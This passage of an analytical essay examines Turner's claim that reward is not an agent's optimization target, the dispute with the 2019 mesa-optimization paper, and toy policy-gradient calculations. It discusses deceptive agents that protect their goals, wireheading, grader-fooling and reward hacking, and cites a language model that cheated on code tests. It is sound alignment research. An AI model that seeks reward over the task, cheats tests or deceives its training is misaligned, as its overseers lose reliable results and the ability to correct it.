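Taken strictly, the note puts the pizza example outside the essay's scope, since a person planning an evening out is probably doing something closer to the model-based planning that Byrnes describes. It also excludes Turner's evidence about why people don't wirehead. On his website, Turner adds that he expects similar conclusions for model-based algorithms, and that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation comes from search at the time it acts. He does expect AIXI, which relies entirely on search,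 to optimize reward.

### Objectives that are safe to maximize

Turner ends by advising researchers to distrust any argument that assumes agents optimize reward, and to treat wireheading as unlikely unless someone can explain how thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate an agent's decisions. They should predict an agent's behavior from the reinforcement it has received, and ask which policies would score highest mainly to find possible failures worth examining. Above all, they should stop looking for "outer objectives" that are safe to maximize. He thinks training won't produce an agent that maximizes the specified objective, so researchers should work out how to develop good cognition in the agent.

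Some of this advice predates Turner's essay of December 2022. Mikulik proposed end-to-end alignment in 2019, and in 2020 Ngo recommended that designers worry less about the extreme optimum of a reward function, in a passage that Turner quotes. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't give this advice, because it treats the mismatch between the two objectives as the problem to solve. Turner goes further than Mikulik or Ngo by telling researchers to give up the search altogether.

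Turner gives his main reason in the December 2022 essay, where he argues against a two-step approach that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described in an interview. Designers first write an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that pursues only that objective. Suppose they want diamonds, and they train an agent on a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the approach succeeds, the agent cares about high estimates. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whereas an agent that cared about diamonds would not. Turner is 95 percent confident that such plans will exist for any objective of this kind.

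Turner argues that the need for a flawless grader comes from inner alignment, the attempt to make the agent care about the grader's output. Designers who don't attempt this can use a much rougher grader. He compares this to sculpture, where the chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws in themselves.

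Turner's evidence that good values can arise in this way comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to maximize the output of his brain's reward circuitry. In the terminology of 2019, his loyalty to his friends is an inner alignment failure. Turner concludes that anyone who tries to solve inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He estimates that this evidence is worth about one bit, so someone who had thought the two approaches equally promising would now give inner alignment one chance in three.

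Turner makes an exception for chess, where a program can check exactly whether a player has won, so designers may as well reward winning. He also agrees that, other things equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad. This matters because if the agent in the maze finds that it can get the bonus by stepping in and out of the corridor, REINFORCE will strengthen that behaviour, even if the agent never comes to value reward. Designers who give up on a perfect objective therefore still have to look for mistakes in the reward that could reinforce bad behaviour.

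In the December 2025 essay, Turner calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming and says that his 2022 essay was not about it. He uses "reward optimization" to mean trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A commenter on the December essay gave an example that seemed to fit both descriptions, and suspected that the distinction "might not be very natural". The terminal and the corridor bonus fall clearly on opposite sides of the distinction, but it would be harder to draw for an agent whose task was to make a program return a particular number.

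### What Turner said he was adding

In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner credits Mikulik's "Utility ≠ Reward" with the point that training uses reward to optimize an agent without necessarily producing an agent that optimizes for reward. He says his own essay "goes further in several ways" and names two: the type claim that reward should not be viewed as encoding a goal at all, and the prediction that trained agents probably won't try to strongly optimize any reward signal.

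The footnote doesn't mention credit assignment, which Turner relies on for most of his case, and it compares his essay only with Mikulik's. But Drexler had stated the type claim in 2019, and Byrnes had predicted in 2021 that his planning agents would have at most a weak drive towards reward. Turner's prediction covers agents without built-in planning, which Byrnes had largely set aside. Turner says he isn't sure who came up with the idea, and in another footnote he reports meeting several alignment researchers who had already absorbed it, "perhaps not in so many words".

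### Whom Turner was answering

In 2022 Turner presented the essay as a correction to the field of reinforcement learning. Besides the standard textbook, he quotes a survey article that describes the agent's task as finding the policy that yields the most reinforcement over the long run. This quotation is weak evidence of a mistake, because "agent" may refer to the learning algorithm, which does have that task. Turner also disagrees with Byrnes's remark that experts sometimes talk sloppily about agents planning to maximize reward. He thinks many experts actually believe that agents do this, as he himself did after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

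He gives a different emphasis in the December 2025 essay. There he recalls that prominent thinkers in 2022 confidently predicted disaster on the basis of reward optimization, and that they seemed to assume it followed from the definition of reinforcement learning. His example is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

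The list doesn't fit that description well. In item 16, Yudkowsky says that even hard training on an exact loss function doesn't create an AI that goes on pursuing that function in new environments, and he gives the usual example of humans and genetic fitness. This is the separation claim, and it is incompatible with the idea that agents pursue reward by definition. He does discuss the dangers of maximizing reward in item 18, but conditionally, with the words "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". Item 20 is also conditional, and describes what would happen if an AI perfectly learned and maximized the rewards that human operators assign.

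Item 19 comes closer to what Turner had in mind. Yudkowsky writes there that, insofar as current methods work at all, their design on paper suits them only for aligning a system with direct functions of its sense data and rewards. He treats reward as what training would align the system with if it succeeded, though he doesn't predict that it will. A reader who accepts the type claim would object to treating reward this way. So Turner can reasonably criticize the MIRI list for its view of what reward functions are for, but the list is a poor example of the assumption that trained agents will want reward.

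Turner's better example is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, though it dates from after the essay. In a retrospective comment, Turner recalls Bengio claiming in a talk at an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximize reward outside their training environment, and being incredulous when Turner disagreed. Another commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that the training process searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the policies themselves, but added that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that was hard to reconcile with his slides.

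## What the authors said about whether the point was new

The argument over whether the point was new took place in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. A co-author of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, apparently Chris van Merwijk, wrote that the essay's basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in that paper. He said he might have missed something and asked Turner to state briefly what was different. Evan Hubinger, another co-author, also replied to Turner but defended the paper in a different way.

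In his first comment, van Merwijk says that the paper contains the point, but a sentence later he says only that the paper implies it. The second claim is much weaker, since someone can know the REINFORCE rule for years without working out everything it implies about trained networks.

He also wrote that he was still surprised when people who had read the 2019 paper took certain wireheading scenarios seriously. He thought it plausible that he and his co-authors hadn't communicated everything he had in mind.

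### Two sentences that differ in one word

Turner answered that only half of his essay argued that wireheading was improbable. The other half argued that a reward function isn't the same kind of thing as a utility function. He said he had only skimmed the 2019 paper again, but that it consistently called reward functions objectives. He quoted its definition of the reward-result gap, which calls the reward used in training "the base objective". He considered this usage reasonable, since everyone else talked that way. But he wrote that he couldn't get his own point from the paper "even already knowing the insight and looking for it".

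A skim can easily miss something. On the type claim, though, a closer reading of the paper gives the same result.

Van Merwijk responded by asking whether there was any difference between two statements. Both say that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already has, and that the reward function doesn't encode the model's goal, but one calls the reward function an objective and the other denies that it is one. He suspected that the denial adds nothing about how a trained network works once someone accepts the part about reinforcement.

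Suppose two engineers each accept a different one of the statements in the maze example with a single weight. When the agent turns left and reaches the exit, both calculate the same change to the weight. If the designers freeze the policy and move it to a new maze, both engineers work out its behaviour from that weight. No experiment on the agent could show that only one of them is right.

They might still judge the agent differently. If it ignores the corridor bonus and looks only for the exit, only the engineer who calls the reward function an objective can say that the agent fails to pursue part of its objective. This could lead them to make different changes before the next training run, but it isn't a disagreement about what the current agent will do.

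Turner thought "objective" was the wrong description of reward, and compared using it to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk answered that "objective" is ill-defined, and that by his own definition a criterion for reinforcing computations counts as one. He therefore saw whether reward is an objective as a question about the word, not about mathematics or the world. That seems right as far as the meaning of the word goes, because people don't agree on what "objective" means well enough to settle the question, as they do with "red".

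A word can still mislead people when it isn't false. Someone who hears "objective" may be more likely than someone who hears "reinforcement schedule" to predict that the agent will use the terminal in the corner of the maze. One could test this by giving two groups of readers the same description of the maze, with a different term in each copy, and asking what the frozen policy will do. Neither man offered such evidence, and both relied on their experience of correcting other people. Van Merwijk accepted that the word might in practice fail to get the mechanism across.

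In a reply to someone else, Turner distinguished reward as a function over some mathematical domain from reward as the set of reinforcement events that actually happen. This distinction gives his vocabulary a clearer purpose, because "objective" suggests the whole function, including its values in mazes the agent never enters, while "schedule" suggests the events. Only the events change the weights. An engineer who remembers this won't try to predict the agent's behavior from parts of the function that training never sampled, but an engineer who says "objective" can remember it too.

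Both of van Merwijk's statements include a claim he and Turner agreed on, that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner's correction of November 2022 means that this claim is an approximation for REINFORCE and similar algorithms.

### Hubinger's defence of the word

Hubinger defended the paper's wording on other grounds. He wrote that reward functions are often structured as objectives, and that in most situations someone with access to a system like AIXI, an idealized planner, could build a reward maximizer directly. He agreed that this isn't always true, but thought it was common enough that it made sense for the 2019 paper to focus on it.

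Turner wasn't sure what "structured as objectives" meant. He took it to mean that people try to express what they want by giving more reward to more desirable states. He agreed that people do this, and said he used to think about reward functions this way himself, but he thought it was generally a mistake. The known exceptions to his arguments were AIXI and other hand-written planners, and he didn't believe such designs would lead to artificial general intelligence. He called the phrase "base objective" a misstep that had sent the discussion in a strange direction, and suggested "cognitive-update-generator" instead.

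Hubinger and Turner were partly talking about different things. Hubinger was describing how people write reward functions, and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze does look like a statement of what the designers want. Turner was describing how that reward affects training, which is compatible with Hubinger's description.

Hubinger's answer is somewhat at odds with van Merwijk's. If calling reward an objective was purely a matter of terminology, the authors could have replaced the word throughout without changing what they meant. But Hubinger says they chose to concentrate on reward functions that do express an objective. That is a decision about which cases to study, and it is a good reason to think the paper doesn't contain the type claim.

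In a separate comment, Hubinger claimed priority for something narrower. He wrote that the 2019 paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function. His description is accurate, and the point amounts to the separation claim. Turner had also complained that he had little idea how to improve a reward function so that it produces better thinking, because he didn't know how reward schedules map onto what a network learns. Hubinger replied that he had made precisely this point in an essay of his own. Turner agreed with the passage Hubinger quoted but thought it too mild to correct the mistakes he saw.

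### What the deception argument is evidence of

Turner wanted to know where the 2019 paper had explained the mechanism. He remembered mostly arguments about what training selects for, and he asked for examples of others who had explained which computations credit assignment reinforces.

In a reply he called "very late", van Merwijk wrote that the idea of reinforcing earlier computations was "completely core" to the argument about deception. In that argument, training reinforces an existing model because the model understands what training rewards, and he asked how anyone could make sense of this without the idea of reinforcement. He said it was only a metaphor to describe a base optimizer as trying to achieve an objective and failing because the model deceives it. He added that he wasn't claiming the paper had communicated the point well.

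The rhetorical question has an answer, because Hubinger and colleagues say the agent's goal survives because it is under no pressure to change. A reader could therefore follow the deception argument without picturing reward as something that strengthens computations. This doesn't contradict what van Merwijk remembers, since the authors may well have pictured reward that way while writing an argument that didn't depend on it.

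Turner partly agreed. He wrote that he did "totally buy" that the authors had good implicit models of how reward shapes a network, and he thought most machine learning practitioners did too, since they know how to use reward shaping. He complained that people didn't use this knowledge when they reasoned about selecting for high-reward models. He still thought that he would not have written the 2019 paper as it stands if he had consciously absorbed the lesson of his own essay. Van Merwijk objected to "implicit" and insisted that the authors had understood the point very explicitly and that it informed all their thinking.

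Another commenter contrasted the 2019 paper with their own comment under Turner's essay. They said the paper mostly deals with training that updates a model at the end of each episode, much as evolution acts between generations, whereas they had mostly imagined a planner that learns continually, as a person does within a lifetime. Suppose someone has an inherited wish for lots of raspberries to get eaten. If they are thinking about evolution, they should try to have many descendants, who will tend to share the wish and eat raspberries. If they are thinking about learning within their lifetime, they should avoid addictive drugs, which would replace the wish with a craving. The first case resembles the deceptive agent that collects reward to keep its goal, and the second resembles the trash robot that leaves the reward button alone.

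The contrast explains well why one agent seeks reward and the other avoids it. But it doesn't distinguish the paper from Turner's own essay, because his 2023 note limits the essay to algorithms on the same side of the contrast as the paper's.

### How far recollection can settle it

Van Merwijk, one of the paper's five authors, wrote that "we all understood" the point. He was in a position to know, and his account is more believable because he admitted that the paper might have explained the point badly. But he was recalling his and his colleagues' thinking several years later, with Turner's formulation in front of him, which makes it easy to recognize an idea as one's own. He also had an interest in the answer, as did Turner, who wanted his essay to be new.

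Sources from before July 2022 avoid this problem. Hubinger and his co-authors last revised their paper on 1 December 2021, nearly eight months before the essay appeared, so nothing in it is a response to Turner. The introduction to Hubinger's AXRP interview, from February 2021, describes the topic as how a learned model's goals could differ from the goals "we used to select the learned model". An informed interviewer thus summarized the paper as the separation claim, in the language of selection. This supports Turner's impression of how people talked about the paper, though one wouldn't expect a one-sentence introduction to explain how gradients work.

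Van Merwijk also suggested why Turner might sincerely believe he had said something new. Person A has an idea and explains it. Person B doesn't get the idea from that explanation, works it out, writes a new explanation and concludes that A's explanation never contained the idea. Person C then does the same with B's explanation. Van Merwijk thought Turner was probably person B.

Van Merwijk drew his evidence from Turner's complaint that people would tell him his point was obvious or already known, and that some of them then went on making the same mistakes. Van Merwijk thought this almost proved that Turner's essay hadn't conveyed the idea to those people either. He reported the same experience from telling people, mostly away from the forum, that one shouldn't generally expect a trained agent to wirehead unless the option was present in the training environment. He would have expected readers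 of the 2019 paper to see this already, and some did, but many didn't.

The story does rule out inferring from readers' mistakes that the 2019 paper lacked the idea. By the same reasoning, similar mistakes after 2022 would show that Turner's essay lacked it too. But the story can't establish that A and B had the same idea. Person B may have added something without being able to say exactly what, and only a comparison of the two explanations would reveal it. In this comment, van Merwijk said he wasn't claiming that the models the paper tried to explain were the same as those in Turner's essay, only that the essay's basic idea was definitely part of the paper.

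Turner said he would think his points less likely to be new, and more likely to be existing ones put in different terms, if he found several comments that clearly explained how reward builds up computations, written before his essay by people he hadn't influenced. Byrnes's 2021 essay, which Turner quotes, seems to meet much of that standard, but it focuses on agents with built-in planning, so some of what Turner says may still be new. A reader also pointed out under Turner's essay that Drexler had briefly made a similar point in 2019.

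### Who was making the mistake

Ngo wrote that Turner's advice strongly reminded him of a change in his own thinking, which he had tried to convey in his 2020 report. He thought Turner had stated it "far too strongly", and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, including in reinforcement learning. In particular, he objected that Turner treated as suspect any reasoning from the premise that agents optimize reward, which assumes that the people reasoning this way meant the premise in the mistaken sense. Ngo admitted that he had once done so himself, but he suggested first looking for ways to read other people's statements as consistent with Turner's point.

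Turner replied that he had considered whether most alignment researchers already understood the point but regularly wrote things that suggested they didn't, and he thought it unlikely. Hubinger thought that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake but that by 2022 most serious ones understood the distinction. Another commenter, whose account fell between these two, also often had to explain that reward may not be what an agent optimizes, and found that people understood the point when they heard it but hadn't applied it to the rest of their reasoning. That would explain why one researcher could be told the point was obvious while another kept finding errors, sometimes from the same people.

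Turner sometimes misread other people's work. He had criticized *Reward is enough*, whose authors include Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The paper proposes that the objective of maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A commenter pointed out that this is consistent with Turner's position, because training for reward could produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained policy wants reward. Turner reread the paper, conceded that he had misunderstood part of it and provisionally withdrew his comment, although he still believed that Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

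To avoid such misunderstandings, the same commenter spoke separately of the algorithm's optimization target and the policy's, and never of the agent's. In the red-door maze, the algorithm's target is expected return and the policy's target may be red objects. The commenter disliked Turner's title because it implies there is only one target. They compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are confused when they say evolution optimizes for it. The commenter also predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would give broadly sensible answers if asked in these terms.

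Van Merwijk made the same complaint about the title, and said that the 2019 paper had introduced the terms base optimizer and mesa-optimizer to distinguish the two things. The commenter's terms make this distinction more simply. A policy can have a target in this looser sense without searching for anything, so the terms also cover the reflex policy that turns towards red. The paper's definition of a mesa-objective doesn't apply to that policy.

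Whether readers found the essay familiar, doubtful or obvious depended a good deal on which claim they took it to be making. Paul Christiano, who apparently wrote a long comment near the top of the discussion, didn't regard the essay as old news, because he doubted that it was right. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour it over time. This is an objection to the improbability claim, whereas Hubinger had the separation claim in mind when he said that the point was familiar. Another reader narrowed Turner's thesis to the claim that training a policy with current methods doesn't *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximize reward, and found this version more obvious but less interesting.

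### A rereading and a review

Turner later went back to Mikulik's "Utility ≠ Reward" and wrote that he was pleasantly surprised by how it handled the subject, including its hedges. He now thought it more likely that at least some people had understood these points before him, though he had become more pessimistic for other reasons that he didn't give. This admission deserves some weight because it goes against his own interest, but it is quite limited, since it concerns Mikulik's essay and not the 2019 paper, and Turner didn't specify which points he meant.

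Looking back on his essay, Turner called it the most important post he wrote in 2022, but he wished he had stated its lessons more plainly and thought in-group terminology had limited its reach. Van Merwijk had conceded much the same about the 2019 paper.

Olli Järviniemi's review of Turner's essay is the best evidence of what the two texts conveyed to a reader. He had first learned about the inner alignment problem from the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it, and could repeat terms such as "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" without really understanding them. Some months later he read Turner's essay and "then it clicked". He thought it helped that Turner didn't have to introduce four terms combining "base" or "mesa" with "optimizer" or "objective", and that Turner replaced the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Järviniemi also found the essay meandering, but he couldn't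 think of a better way to make its point.

This is one person's experience, and the order in which he read the explanations may have mattered. Months of puzzling over the 2019 terms could have prepared him for an explanation that would have meant less to a newcomer. Still, he had no part in the dispute over priority, and he reports trying both explanations.

His review describes the essay's first contribution as an advance in teaching the inner alignment problem, which is the paper's own subject. On this point he agrees with van Merwijk that the idea was already in the paper, though the paper hadn't made it clear to him. He also credits Turner with encouraging people to think about how updates change a network, which goes beyond explaining inner alignment more clearly.

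Järviniemi later withdrew the review, partly because he was unsure of the details of the algorithms and partly out of deference to people who disagreed with Turner. He reinstated it with a clarification after someone asked why he no longer endorsed it. He still agreed that reward isn't an agent's target by definition, but he now considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He gave the example of Anthropic's language model Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated on the tests meant to check its code.

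## What the learning rule implies: a worked comparison

Turner and van Merwijk disagreed about whether the 2019 paper's way of describing training leaves something out, and arithmetic can settle part of their disagreement. Selection reasoning compares finished policies, while update reasoning starts from the current weights. If the two always gave the same answer, preferring one would be a matter of taste.

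### The policy gradient, term by term

The maze example applied REINFORCE to one weight and one choice. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the rule for a network with many weights and an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent observes $s_t$ and takes the action $a_t$.

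- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. It has one entry for each weight, and no reward appears in it.
- $G_t$ is the return from that step onwards. This is where reward enters.
- $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, usually an estimate, learned from earlier rewards, of the return to expect from that situation. If the baseline at the start of the maze is 0.6, an agent that gets out on its third move (a return of 0.81) becomes more likely to repeat its first move. One that gets out on its ninth (0.43) becomes less likely to.
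- $\gamma^{t-1}$ shrinks the changes for later steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Under this learning rule, the labels are the actions the agent happened to take, weighted by how well they turned out. The rule therefore can't directly reinforce an action the agent never tries.

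The formula comes from asking how to raise the expected return. For a single choice with reward $r(a)$ for action $a$, and no baseline,

$$J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

The last step works because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. $J$ is the quantity we compare between policies when we reason about selection, and the expression on the right is the average update. So the average update is a small step up the gradient of expected return, and the two descriptions can't contradict each other on this point.

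The derivation treats the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it. A reward of 1 after a given action changes the weights in the same way whether it comes from a formula, a person pressing a button or a faulty sensor.

### One rewarded choice

This example is an illustration, not a model of any real system. An agent has to choose between a red door and a patch of plain floor. It scores each option by multiplying the option's features by weights and adding the products. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its score minus the other's.

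The red door has the features red = 2 and door = 1, as if the network represented colour more strongly than shape. The floor has neither feature. Both weights start at 0, so at first the agent chooses the door half the time. The door brings a reward of 1, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline.

For a softmax, the gradient of the log probability is the features of the chosen option minus the average features of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent chooses the door, the change in the weights for red and door is

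$$\Delta w = 1 \times 1 \times \big[(2, 1) - 0.5 \times (2, 1)\big] = (1,\ 0.5)$$

The designers now freeze the weights and offer the agent a red object that isn't a door and a blue door. The red object scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the blue door scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so $d$ is 1.5 and the agent picks the red object about 82 percent of the time. If we swap the feature sizes, so that red = 1 and door = 2, the same reward for the same choice produces an agent that picks the blue door about 82 percent of the time.

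Selection by return can't predict either result. In training, the agent's behaviour depends only on the red door's score, which is twice the red weight plus the door weight. Many pairs of weights give the same score:

| Red weight | Door weight | Chooses the red door in training | Chooses the red object over the blue door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 82% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 92% | 8% |

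An agent that responds only to red and one that responds only to doors earn the same reward in training, as in the 2019 paper's red-door maze. But an update from weights of zero produces the middle row. Doubling the reward would give weights of 2 and 1, and the agent would pick the red object 95 percent of the time. Here the reward determines how far the weights move in the direction set by the features.

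The update also raised the red weight from zero, although colour had not affected the agent's choice. Turner's correction of November 2022 covers this case.

### Adding a bias to selection

Selection reasoning never relied on scores alone. Hubinger emphasized on AXRP that training also has inductive biases, and one such bias gives the right answer here. Suppose that among policies with equal scores, training favours the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. The sums for the three rows of the table are 1.56, 1.25 and 6.25. The middle row has the smallest sum of all the pairs of weights that give the same training behaviour, so selection with this bias picks the same policy as the update.

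But the bias depends on the starting point. Suppose earlier training has left the agent with a door weight of 2 and a red weight of 0. It already chooses the red door 88 percent of the time, so one more reward changes the weights only slightly, to 0.24 for red and 2.12 for door. It then picks the red object 16 percent of the time, compared with the 83 percent or so we would expect from a bias towards small weights.

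One can repair the selection account by saying that training favours the policy closest to where it started. That is correct for this example, but it restates the mechanism claim in terms of selection, because the result now depends on what the network already computed. So selection reasoning may be able to reproduce the answers that update reasoning gives, but update reasoning helps us find out which bias to use.

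*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 paper from the research group Geodesic, examines how long the starting point matters, using a softmax over three actions, each with its own weight. On average, an action's weight changes in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. Suppose two actions have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the third has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.3, so the first action's weight rises twice as fast as the second's (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07), and its lead grows. The paper proves that this lead always grows if training follows the exact gradient. When training uses small random samples, runs that start with equal probabilities can end with different actions dominant.

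The same mathematics applies if the softmax is over motives and two of them lead to the same actions in training. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with different shares of two such motives had identical success rates during training but behaved differently in new situations.

Unequal rewards give a different result. Geodesic considers an AI that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. For illustration, suppose it starts out solving tasks honestly 20 percent of the time, cheating 1 percent of the time and failing the rest. The average reward is 0.17, so the weights for honesty and cheating rise in the ratio of 0.126 to 0.008, and honest work becomes common first. By the time the AI works honestly 99 percent of the time and cheats the other 1 percent, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, so cheating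 begins to replace it. In this model, training with exact gradients eventually reaches the highest reward from any of these starting points.

The starting point can therefore permanently determine which policy training produces when two score the same, but if one scores better, the starting point only delays the shift to it. Training may end before that shift is complete, in which case comparing scores identifies the policy training was moving toward rather than the one it produced.

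### Expected reward as a feature

Christiano apparently objected that training will come to favour a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded, because such a policy scores higher. The agent needn't stumble on a reward button to get that advantage, because ordinary training will sometimes reward something other than completing the task unless the designers take extraordinary care.

Christiano called the higher score a strong and "mechanistic" reason to expect such a policy. Turner replied that it explains why something should happen, whereas he used "mechanistic" for the chain of causes by which it does happen. He gave the example of a maze, where updates have to build features that distinguish exits from walls if the agent is to move right when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there. Nothing similar requires the agent to compute the contents of a computer register.

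Christiano also asked why, on Turner's view, the language model GPT-3 would ever have started to think about what words mean and not just which words occur together. Turner answered that text prediction is different because its training gives exact gradients towards the right output. He later gave similar reasons for his November 2022 correction.

We can put the objection into the example by giving the agent a feature for expected reward. Suppose it learns three tasks. In each, the rewarded option has an expected-reward feature of size 1, shared by all three tasks, and a feature of size 1 that belongs to that task alone. The other option has no features. All weights start at 0, and the agent makes one rewarded choice in each task in turn:

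| Task | Chance of the rewarded choice beforehand | Expected-reward weight afterwards | That task's own weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 62% | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Third | 71% | 1.17 | 0.29 |

The shared weight rises every time, while each task's own weight rises only once. The shared weight also makes later tasks easier, so their own weights rise less. If we now offer the agent a choice in the first task between reward without the task and the task without reward, it takes the reward 66 percent of the time. After ten such tasks, the shared weight is 2.26 and the tenth task's own weight is 0.10, so the agent takes the reward 90 percent of the time when given the same choice in the tenth task.

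*Reward is not the optimization target* concedes that a broad curriculum may work this way, but replies that such a curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that just do the tasks. In this example, an agent that used only the task features could indeed score as high. But the updates still favour the shared feature, so here Turner's own kind of reasoning counts against his prediction.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the shared feature represents, though. It could equally be "this is what the instructions ask for". If every rewarded option had both that feature and expected reward, both features would end with a weight of 0.95. Training on a wider range of tasks favours whatever features the tasks share, and expected reward is only one candidate.

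Grading errors could favour the pursuit of reward specifically. Suppose that graders mistakenly reward a wrong answer in the first task, and that the agent with the weights in the table foresees this. The wrong answer then has the expected-reward feature, and the right answer has the task feature. If the agent gives the wrong answer and is rewarded, the expected-reward weight rises from 1.17 to 1.51 and the task weight falls from 0.50 to 0.16. This is the difference in scores that Christiano describes, shown in a single update.

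The conclusion also depends on how strongly the network initially represents expected reward. If that representation had a size of 0.2 instead of 1, the agent that has learned three tasks would take the reward over the first task only 39 percent of the time. If the size were 0, the weight would never change. The size may be close to 0 in a network trained from scratch to pick up trash, but it may be larger in a language model that has read about reinforcement learning.

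*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models the same question in more detail. It divides an agent's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The agent gets better at both with practice, and practice on one task also helps with similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do, then a greater variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

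The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that what an agent learns without thinking about reward doesn't help it when it does think about reward. A commenter objected that the model also omits the effort of thinking about reward. If an agent needs the local skill anyway, it may have little reason to learn a second one. The three-task example has a similar weakness, because its agent gets a correct expectation of reward without any effort.

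### What the examples leave out

The feature sizes in these examples are arbitrary and fixed, so the percentages mean little outside them.

In a real network, training changes the features as well as the weights on them. Turner suggests in a footnote that networks learn more easily when they can build on concepts they already have. For instance, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. Fixed features can't represent this effect, because it depends on how features develop.

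The result also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the change to each weight so the first step is about the same size for every weight. In the red-door example, a first step of 1 for both weights would make the preference for the red object 73 percent instead of 82.

These agents don't foresee their own updates either. In the discussion with Christiano, Turner imagined an agent that likes raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and could enter a maze for a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that the blueberry would change what it likes, it can avoid the update by staying out of the maze. The formula supports him, since the average push towards the blueberry is about 0.1 if the agent enters the maze one time in a thousand, and about 0.0001 if it enters one time in a million. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict the update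 could also predict the reward, and that an ordinary planning algorithm would go for the blueberry. Who is right depends on whether the agent chooses by predicted reward or by what it already likes.

### Selection acting on parts of a network

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, combines the two descriptions. It applies selection to "cognitive patterns", computations inside a network that affect its behaviour, whereas the 2019 paper mostly compared whole networks. The essay's example is Turner's routine for grabbing trash. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it.

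The essay suggests measuring a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of actions change. In the red-door example, the trained agent chooses the door 92 percent of the time. Removing the red weight lowers this to 62 percent, while removing the door weight lowers it only to 88 percent, so the red pattern has more influence than the door pattern.

The essay uses a causal diagram to predict which patterns training will favour. A coding agent's actions affect which tests its program passes and how a reward model rates it. These determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when developers deploy the agent. Three kinds of motivation do equally well in this diagram. The first is wanting reward, or something close to it. The second is wanting some distant outcome that requires influence after training, as the deceptive agent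 of the 2019 paper does. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

The diagram also distinguishes the reward used in updates from the copy recorded in the log files, which doesn't affect the updates. An agent might want the logged number to be high. Training strengthens this motive if the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, but not if it edits the logs directly.

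Since several motives fit equally well, the essay adds "implicit priors", a broad category that includes habits from earlier training and tendencies towards simpler or faster computation. The essay also gives a reason to doubt the patchwork. When an agent has no specialized drive for a new task, training strengthens whatever general motive produces the right action, as it strengthened the shared feature in the three-task example. A patchwork might still suffice if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

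The behavioral selection model keeps Turner's account of how a pattern gains influence but mostly leaves out the order of events. The essay acknowledges that an agent caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded, and says its model will probably be of little help where such path-dependence is strong. A prior can include the starting weights but not accidents during training, so in Geodesic's runs with equal starting probabilities, it could at best have given the odds of each outcome.

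*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, instead names how an AI's own reflection affects its motives as the most important omission. Turner's robot that leaves the reward button alone would be an example.

### Target states and success metrics

*Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes two meanings of the word "goal" instead of dividing up the training process. A target state is a state of the world that an agent aims at, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that represents how valuable a state is, such as the reward that follows eating the ice cream. Agents typically acquire target states by optimizing for a success metric. In the red-door example, the success metric is the reward of 1, and the trained agent's target state, if it has one, is mostly being near red things.

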